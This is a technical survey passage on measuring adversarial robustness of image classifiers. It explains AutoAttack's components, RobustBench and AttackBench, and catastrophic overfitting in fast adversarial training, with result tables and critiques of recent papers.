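Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that their signs might not cover every case of masking. Ma and colleagues report that checks for these signs do not detect imbalanced gradients, and Naseer and colleagues found that defences with label smoothing generally pass them. Researchers nevertheless came to treat passing these checks as sufficient evidence that robustness is genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), their study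 of defences that inject random noise into the network.

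## Standard attack ensembles and what they leave unmeasured

Because a single attack can fail without any sign that it has, evaluators usually run several attacks with different weaknesses and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The standard set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines two versions of PGD with an automatic step size, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that uses no gradients. The user chooses only the norm and ε, so can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

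### Automatic step sizes

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε. At a budget of ε = 8/255, that is 16 levels, enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

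Suppose the loss rises in 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), so the step size drops to 8 levels. If the loss then rises in 16 of the next 19 steps (84%), the step size stays at 8. Long steps early in the run explore the whole permitted region, and shorter ones later refine the best result. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which is called momentum.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the models where APGD lost, PGD did best with steps as long as 2ε, which suggests that the models' gradients were misleading and that PGD was working as a kind of random search.

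APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, slightly lower than the 54.84% left by the most successful version of PGD. Changing the loss had a larger effect. APGD reduced average accuracy to 48.53% when it used an untargeted loss that Croce and Hein had designed.

### The DLR loss and targeted attacks

That loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

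Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, so a positive loss means the network has misclassified the image.

For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives −200/400, which is also −1/2. The factor cancels for every image, so the loss surface and its gradient stay the same. With cross-entropy, the same scaling made the gradient underflow to zero, and PGD never moved. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either, because the formula contains only differences between logits.

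The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, it would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image. The loss would then be −1 for all such images, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

The untargeted DLR loss pushes up whichever wrong class is currently highest, even if another would be easier to reach. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which aims at one chosen class t:

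targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted version runs the attack nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting lowered the measured accuracy of the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.03% to 44.28%. It lowered the accuracy of the network trained with adversarial interpolation from 49.40% to 37.54%, even though the untargeted attack had five random restarts.

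The nine runs are slow. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) timed the variants on recent robust networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 68.23% accuracy after 276 seconds, and targeted APGD left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds. The paper's own untargeted version, which takes a few steps on other losses before switching to DLR, left 67.44% after 275 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet it came within 0.12 points of the targeted attack in a fifth of the time. Running it alongside the targeted attack lowered scores by at most about a tenth of a point, so it is useful as a faster substitute but adds little to a full test.

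### FAB and Square Attack

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, took a different approach. Their attack, FAB, looks for the closest adversarial example instead of the highest loss. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates how far away the boundary with another class l is. Under the ℓ∞ norm the estimate is

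distance to class l ≈ |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖₁

Suppose class A's logit is 0.3 below that of the correct class, and changing every colour value by one level in the best direction narrows the gap by 0.05. Class A is then about 6 levels away. Class B's logit is 0.4 below, but its gap narrows by 0.1 per level, so it is only 4 levels away. The margin loss would target A because its logit is higher, whereas FAB would target B because it is closer. Comparing every class this way requires a gradient for each one, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack runs FAB separately for nine target classes.

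After choosing a boundary, FAB finds the point on it nearest to the current image and the point on it nearest to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. The second point keeps the search from drifting away from the original. When the network misclassifies the result, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues, so it tends to follow the boundary inwards. Rescaling the logits does not affect the search, because it changes the numerator and denominator of the distance by the same factor.

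One run of FAB gives a distance for each image, and therefore a robust accuracy for every ε, but AutoAttack uses only the result at a single ε.

The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at random and shifts each colour within it, as a block, to +ε or −ε, keeping the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels wide to 4 over 5,000 attempts with AutoAttack's settings on CIFAR-10.

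Gradient masking does not stop this search. For example, against the defence that rounds colour values to multiples of 16, changing a value's perturbation from −8 to +8 levels usually changes the multiple it rounds to. Black-box attacks such as SPSA are less independent of gradient masking, because the gradient they estimate may be misleading.

### Why the ensemble scores below each of its members

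AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order: APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The order affects the compute needed much more than the score, since an image counts as broken whichever attack breaks it.

The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly under each attack alone, and the percentage that survives all four. The last row uses the MNIST budget of 0.3.

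| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| PGD-AT, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

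The last column has the lowest value in every row because the attacks succeed on partly different images. The k-winners-take-all network still classifies 2,044 of the 10,000 test images correctly under Square Attack, but the other attacks succeed on 194 of those. FAB causes no misclassifications on this network, since its 79.28% equals the network's clean accuracy.

For the PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10, combining the four attacks gains only 0.24 points over targeted APGD alone. The larger benefit is that the ensemble protects against one attack failing completely. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the other three fell more than 55 points behind on at least one model.

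### The 2020 re-evaluation

On 48 of those 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 points, but 13 models, including those from the papers on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, dropped by more than 10 points, and 8 of the 13 dropped by more than 30.

On the one remaining model, AutoAttack left 52.84% accuracy, against a reported 52.81%. The reported figure came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which required far more computation than AutoAttack.

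Targeted APGD alone brought robust accuracy below the reported figure on 45 of the 49 models. FAB did so on 39, APGD with cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. Those 17 included all nine MNIST models, and Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on most of the nine.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences with a modified version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 computations. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. All nine defences scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

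These figures cover only the models that Croce and Hein could obtain. Several authors did not reply or could not supply a model, and some of the original scores came from only part of the test set. Sampling error might explain a difference of about one point, but not 30.

### RobustBench's rules and its warning flag

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test but restricts the models it accepts. Croce and colleagues require that a model generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the main sources of shattered, random and vanishing gradients. Testing the excluded defences properly requires an attack written for each one, which no standard test can supply.

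A new entry also needs a public paper and the network's weights, so the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules. It does so for the k-winners-take-all network because the network's output jumps as the image changes. After the three gradient-based attacks, Square Attack lowered this network's accuracy by more than 10 additional points. Croce and colleagues recognised a standard warning sign, a black-box attack beating white-box ones. They ran Square Attack again with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

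AutoAttack now automatically flags a model whenever Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reach. When the benchmark was published, k-winners-take-all was the only flagged entry.

The leaderboard also has a "best known" column, which gives the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, outside evaluations found accuracies 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. The RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and attacks tailored to one defence as complementary, and invites researchers to submit stronger results.

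The "best known" accuracy column is only as informative as the attacks people have run. If nobody has designed an attack for a model, the column just repeats its AutoAttack score. The flag does not solve this problem, because it depends on Square Attack succeeding where the other attacks failed, and it stays off if all four miss the same adversarial examples. AutoAttack can miss many of them. For example, a tailored attack roughly halved the accuracy of the dummy-class network described earlier.

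### What one perturbation size leaves out

Even a perfect attack at 8/255 would measure accuracy at only one perturbation budget. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbations for five test images are 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10 levels on network A, and 4, 6, 14, 16 and 20 levels on network B. With a budget of 8 levels, A scores 100% and B scores 60%, but raising the budget to 12 levels drops A to 0% and leaves B at 60%.

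The robustness-perturbation curve records accuracy at every budget. If d(xᵢ) is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for image xᵢ, the curve is

ρ(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{d(xᵢ) > ε}

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at clean accuracy, because d, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, is zero for an image the network already misclassifies. The curve falls as ε grows. Minimum-norm attacks such as FAB estimate d. No attack can find a successful perturbation smaller than d, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

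The area under the curve is the average, over the test images, of the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail. In the example, it is 9.4 levels for A and 12 levels for B. The average also doesn't show that two images fail at 6 levels or less for B, while none do for A.

### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used these curves to compare attacks. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six public libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image and kept the best perturbation it found. For attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD, they added a search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

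They score each attack by how close it comes to the best result of the whole pool. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, which gives a best-of-pool curve. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best-of-pool curve)

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best-of-pool curve reaches zero, and both areas stop at ε₀. Take a network with 90% clean accuracy and an ε₀ of 20 levels, so that ρ₀ε₀ is 18. If the best-of-pool area is 8 and the attack's area is 10, its optimality is (18 − 10)/(18 − 8), or 80%.

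The same attack could score very differently across implementations. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original version of APGD had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. ART uses five random restarts by default and the original uses one, so ART's version used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller perturbations. The low score is partly a result of this cap, since extra restarts would do no harm with unlimited passes.

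On ImageNet, the original APGD code had an optimality of only 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 97% for the version in AdvLib, another library. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

Some implementations did not work properly. One attack in the Foolbox library found adversarial examples for only 43% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, even with no limit on the perturbation. Another stopped with an error, as did a version of the DeepFool attack in TorchAttacks. In a shorter account, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise users to check an implementation before relying on it. Readers cannot judge a test if the paper names only the attack, such as "APGD", and not the implementation.

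No attack reached 100% optimality in any category, so even the best attacks missed smaller perturbations that others found. The top-ranked attacks under each norm all changed their step size during the run. Fixed step sizes were common among lower-ranked attacks.

### Ensembles with a fixed query budget

AttackBench ranks attacks individually and gives no guidance on which to combine. Scionis, Melis and colleagues addressed this gap in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) by building ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They collected 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, then used 17 to choose the attacks and held out the other 13 for testing. They used 1,000 images for each model.

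Their pool contains seven attacks with different starting points and target classes. One is a new version of APGD that adjusts the perturbation limit ε for each image as it runs, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. They run every attack in the pool for up to 1,000 passes and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. They call the result the attack frontier.

Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much compute. Scionis and colleagues therefore start with no attacks and repeatedly add passes, in multiples of 100, to whichever attack gains the most optimality per pass. This produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 passes and continue if the result is unclear. Versions of APGD take 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes under ℓ∞.

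In AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy takes about 200 passes per image, the nine targeted runs take 1,800, FAB takes 2,700 and Square Attack takes 5,000. An image that withstands every attack therefore takes about 9,700 passes, while one on which the first attack succeeds takes at most 200. The average depends mainly on the model's robustness. Scionis and colleagues measured 195 passes per image for a model with 0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and 6,687 for one with 67.8%.

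The last three columns below give the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the new ensemble lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did at the usual ε.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average passes per image | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 219 to 3,682 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 372 to 7,006 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 192 to 6,691 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Under ℓ∞, the main setting for adversarial training, the new ensembles offer no gain over AutoAttack at the usual ε. With 12,000 passes, they left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did, and they used more compute on every model. Under ℓ2, they left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average.

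The ℓ2 gains come mostly from models trained for ℓ∞. On one such ImageNet model, accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, the two tests agreed to within 0.1 points, even though Scionis and colleagues had used those four to choose the attacks. AutoAttack's scores therefore look more dependable for the norm a model was trained for than for other norms.

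The new ensembles have a clearer advantage when the aim is the whole curve, because they produce it in a single run, while AutoAttack needs a separate run for each ε. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes per model to draw its curves. Their ensembles with 12,000 passes matched or beat those curves in optimality on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

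### Rankings that change with ε

Leaderboard rankings can change substantially with the perturbation budget ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models by AutoAttack score at ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

Some changes in ranking are unavoidable, because models are ranked by clean accuracy at ε = 0, and robust models often have lower clean accuracy. Almost all the crossings under ℓ∞ occur below the usual budget. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models, both for ImageNet, that changed places above it. A ranking at the usual ε is therefore a fair guide to larger ℓ∞ perturbations but a poorer one to smaller ones.

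As an alternative, they rank defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. This removes the need to choose ε, but the ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2, and the one that ranked first under ℓ1 ranked 16th under ℓ∞. The area also gives weight to very large perturbations, up to the size at which the hypothetical model fails on its last image, whether or not robustness at those sizes matters.

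### A frontier made from a pool of attacks

The attack frontier is the best result from a particular pool of attacks, not the true optimum. An average optimality of 99.6% on the held-out models, under ℓ∞ with 12,000 passes, means that an ensemble nearly matches the pool. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, the ensemble can reach 100% optimality and still greatly overestimate robustness.

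The same limit applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, because more passes can only lower its curve further. This shows which model does better under their ensemble but not which is truly more robust, since a different attack might lower the established model's curve as well.

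All seven attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. It has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, which found many adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all network that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had missed. For that network, a frontier built only from gradient-based attacks could be well above the true curve.

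## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training is slow mainly because it runs a multi-step attack on every batch. Single-step methods use FGSM or a close variant instead, so each update takes two forward and backward passes, compared with eleven for training with PGD-10. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 33 minutes for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 116 minutes for PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the times were 2.3 and 7.9 hours.

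In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter drew attention to a failure of single-step training now called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through an ordinary training run, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, often within one epoch (one pass through the training set). The network still resists the single-step attack it trains on, so researchers who track accuracy only under that attack won't see the drop.

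### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at much shorter intervals than earlier work. In one run training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the steep part of the fall took 75 of the epoch's roughly 383 batches.

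In a series with checkpoints 100 batches apart, the last healthy network and the first broken one compare as follows.

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine between two perturbations is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. At 0, the FGSM perturbation is no more aligned with the PGD perturbation than random noise would be. Training on FGSM examples is then close to training on clean images, which probably explains why clean accuracy rises.

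The cosine was also the only warning Pan found, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. Checking once per epoch will usually miss this decline. The epoch-level statistics Pan tried on 11 collapsed runs from the FastAT Benchmark gave a warning in only three. The difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy doesn't work as a warning either, because it sometimes reaches 15 points in healthy runs.

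Testing with a weak multi-step attack can be worse than not testing at all. On the broken network, accuracy under PGD-3, with three steps of 2 levels each, rose to 86%, so a tester who relied on it would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. This is gradient masking, produced here by the training itself.

Images fail at different times during the collapse. Pan tracked each validation image and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median. Those images started with smaller margins (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest). Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

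### Explanations that start from the attack

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, and most explanations of the collapse describe a way that training makes it nonlinear between the clean image and the attacked one.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show the bending directly in *SORA*. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, then tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes, including negative ones, which move the image against the gradient. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at the training attack's step size, but it made errors at some smaller steps. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training attacks that always have the same size and vary little in direction.

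The same distortion can produce abnormal adversarial examples, images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. These become more common during a collapse, and some methods penalise them, but they look more like a symptom than a trigger. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the agreement between gradients at the start and the end of the attack began to fall at batch 3,775. FGSM and PGD accuracy separated visibly at about batch 3,825, and the share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradients did. Training already computes both gradients, so using their agreement as a warning adds almost no computation.

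Another suspected cause is the sign function in FGSM. It moves a colour value up by 8 levels for a gradient of 0.0001 and down by 8 for a gradient of −0.0001, so a slight change in the weights can reverse much of the perturbation. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) tested this by leaving the 35% of colour values with the smallest gradients unchanged. Training on CIFAR-10 stayed stable, and the model reached 47.55% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

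Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, make a related argument about concentrated gradients. They measure concentration with a participation ratio borrowed from quantum mechanics,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,

which estimates how many colour values really matter to the gradient g. For four values with gradients (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) it is 4. For (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it is about 1.7, yet FGSM still moves all four values by the full budget. The ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins.

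In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which images trigger the collapse. They divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable with larger perturbations on high-confidence images, but larger perturbations on low-confidence images, most of which were already misclassified, tended to cause a collapse. This fits Pan's finding that small-margin images fail first.

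### The weight-drift account

Pan objects that these explanations concern the attack or the loss and leave open where the weights have gone and why training can't bring them back. The answer Pan proposes rests on a comparison with averaged weights. After every batch, the training program updates a running average,

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w,

where w stands for the current weights. While the current weights collapsed, the averaged ones kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44 to 46%.

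Pan took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and tested networks along the straight line between each pair, recomputing the FGSM attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy dropped by 69 to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the second half of the line. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Training therefore does not correct the drift, and random noise in the updates can carry the weights away.

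The measurement is valuable, but it is less of an alternative to the older explanations than Pan suggests. The loss along the line is computed with FGSM, so it will stay flat if FGSM stops finding errors as the weights move. A loss computed with PGD would presumably rise steeply. The training loss's failure to reflect the drift and the attack's degradation may therefore be the same event. In Pan's own results, the attack's direction deteriorates first.

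The 7.5% figure also makes the loss look a little flatter than it is. Pan's protocol uses strong label smoothing, so with ten classes the loss cannot fall below about 1.4, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. At a loss of 2, a 7.5% change is 0.15, or about a sixth of the range between 1.4 and 2.3.

The weakest part of the explanation is Pan's informal argument that random noise accumulates in the current weights and cancels in the average. If random steps accumulate, their running average also drifts, with a squared distance that grows about a third as fast as that of the current weights. Delay is a simpler explanation for why the average avoids collapse, since 100 batches contribute only 5% of it. In 4 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the current ones. Delay alone does not explain the other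 seven runs, in which the average had not collapsed by the end of training.

Two older observations are hard to reconcile with a quiet, random drift. Golgooni and colleagues found that the weight changes abruptly grew larger in the same epoch as the collapse, though they compared whole epochs, so the jump may have followed the collapse instead of causing it. They also cite work by Li and colleagues, who found brief collapses within runs that ended well, so training can sometimes recover.

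Pan's measurements establish the sequence of events and show that robust weights still exist nearby, with no barrier of high training loss in between. They don't establish what pushes the weights away. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, which Pan accepts has a persistent bias, and that bias violates the assumption behind the noise argument.

### Remedies

The oldest remedy is a random start. FGSM-RS, introduced by Wong and colleagues, shifts each colour value by a random amount of up to ε, takes the FGSM step from there and clips the result to the budget. N-FGSM uses stronger noise, typically up to 2ε, and skips the clipping, so some training images lie outside the budget used in testing. Both methods make the training attack less predictable and add almost no computation.

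Gradient alignment tries to reduce the bending directly. It adds a penalty that grows as the cosine similarity falls between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy. Minimizing this penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, and in the benchmark the method took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM.

Consistency methods penalise the difference between the logits before and after the attack. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derive a bound that shows why this should help. If the attack changes the logits z by Δz, and p is the list of class probabilities on the clean image, then

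CE(z + Δz, y) ≤ CE(z, y) + ⟨Δz, p − 1_y⟩ + ¼‖Δz‖²,

where 1_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. When the logits hardly move, the loss on the attacked image stays close to the loss on the clean one. The bound covers only the perturbation that goes into it, however, so a poor training attack still leaves the rest of the budget unguarded.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images, measured after every epoch, is more than 8 points below its best so far. Pan applied this reset to a single-step method with two consistency terms. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, ending at about 7.5% under AutoAttack, while all four runs with it finished between 50.19% and 50.61%.

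This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. The other run that had collapsed without it did not collapse the second time, even though the reset was not triggered, and Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs fail. The evidence is good for the run that did need rescuing: a reset at a fixed epoch also rescued it (49.99%), whereas a reset with a 10-point threshold came one epoch too late and left it at 7.94%. Even with no collapses in four runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%.

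The reset does little for plain FGSM because the average also drifts, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 38.34%. It also works only if the problem shows up under the validation attack. In one collapsed run, validation PGD-10 accuracy was still 59.2% at the end, while accuracy on the test images was 25.62% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan believes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the two PGD figures come from attacks of different lengths, and ten steps may have been too few for a network with masked gradients.

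None of these remedies prevents collapse in every setting. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, using settings recommended in earlier papers. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 1.90% and a method that penalises abnormal examples scored 1.89%, while their own method, SORA, scored 35.54%. SORA shortens the attack step when the loss curves and draws a random step size for each colour value.

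### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on single-step training use different networks, schedules and data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods, including two PGD baselines, in one codebase. They trained an 18-layer residual network with each method for 100 epochs, using label smoothing and no extra data. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images and tested it at a perturbation size of 8/255.

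The table shows 11 of the methods. Each pair gives accuracy in per cent under PGD-50 and then AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Main addition to plain FGSM | Minutes on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | none | 33 | 42.49 / 37.28 | 21.18 / 16.62 | 20.92 / 14.87 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 32 | 48.27 / 43.09 | 27.32 / 21.42 | 22.85 / 16.33 |
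| N-FGSM | stronger noise, no clipping | 32 | 53.07 / 47.77 | 30.35 / 24.86 | 25.22 / 18.79 |
| GradAlign | gradient alignment | 94 | 52.87 / 47.99 | 30.92 / 25.37 | 24.32 / 17.87 |
| SSAT | smallest step that causes an error | 35 | 51.46 / 38.33 | 23.10 / 18.83 | 17.55 / 11.94 |
| ELLE | penalty on local non-linearity | 49 | 47.19 / 32.46 | 26.34 / 21.21 | 24.91 / 18.81 |
| NuAT | consistency across a whole batch | 49 | 54.63 / 50.10 | 21.63 / 14.41 | 15.08 / 10.20 |
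| FGSM-PGI | start from earlier perturbations, consistency | 44 | 55.82 / 49.89 | 31.85 / 26.29 | 26.29 / 19.55 |
| LIET | start without label information, consistency | 43 | 55.97 / 49.99 | 32.44 / 26.64 | 26.52 / 19.88 |
| PGD-AT | multi-step attack | 116 | 46.31 / 44.33 | 25.82 / 21.44 | 22.78 / 17.04 |
| PGD-AT-WA | multi-step attack, averaged weights | 117 | 54.17 / 50.49 | 31.90 / 26.90 | 26.15 / 19.77 |

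The best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD-AT-WA under AutoAttack, with less than half the training time. They look better under PGD-50. On CIFAR-10, LIET scores 1.8 points above PGD-AT-WA under PGD-50 but 0.5 points below it under AutoAttack. Pan's method with the reset, which Pan tested under the same protocol, was level with PGD-AT-WA under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, reaching 50.45% after a little over an hour of training.

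Plain FGSM training collapses, but it still scores 37.28% here because the protocol averages the weights and can select a checkpoint from before the collapse. The benchmark therefore measures how good a network each method can produce with careful monitoring, and partly obscures how often the method fails.

Some of those failures are visible in the spread between runs. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give this mean and spread. The same arithmetic for PGD-50 puts the third run at about 37%. If that reconstruction is right, a network with almost no robustness passed the checkpoint selection and looked only moderately worse than the other two under 50 steps of PGD.

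SSAT's AutoAttack accuracy varies by only 1.55 points between runs, so the 13-point difference from its PGD-50 accuracy is typical of the method, not the result of one bad run.

NuAT's poor results on the two harder datasets are due more to the weight of its penalty than to the method itself. Pan found that training with a similar penalty collapsed to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 at the weight that worked on CIFAR-10. With about a third of that weight and a stronger second consistency term, it reached 27.15%, higher than any method in the benchmark. Testing every method with the same networks and data doesn't guarantee that each one runs at its best settings.

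### Larger budgets, and a gap without a collapse

The risk of collapse grows with the perturbation budget. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at five budgets and tested each network at its training budget. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| ε | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
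| 2/255 | 74.72 | 71.47 | 73.14 | 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 61.58 | 54.85 | 59.81 | 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 35.77 | 41.65 | 42.43 |
| 12/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.17 | 32.13 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.50 | 25.89 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, plain FGSM training beats both methods that add noise. It has no robustness left at 8/255, though its clean accuracy of 84.89% is the highest of the four methods. Training with a random start also collapses, but at a larger perturbation size.

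The last column is Mehouachi and Jabari's own method, which follows from their argument about concentrated gradients. Its training attack is

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1),  with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

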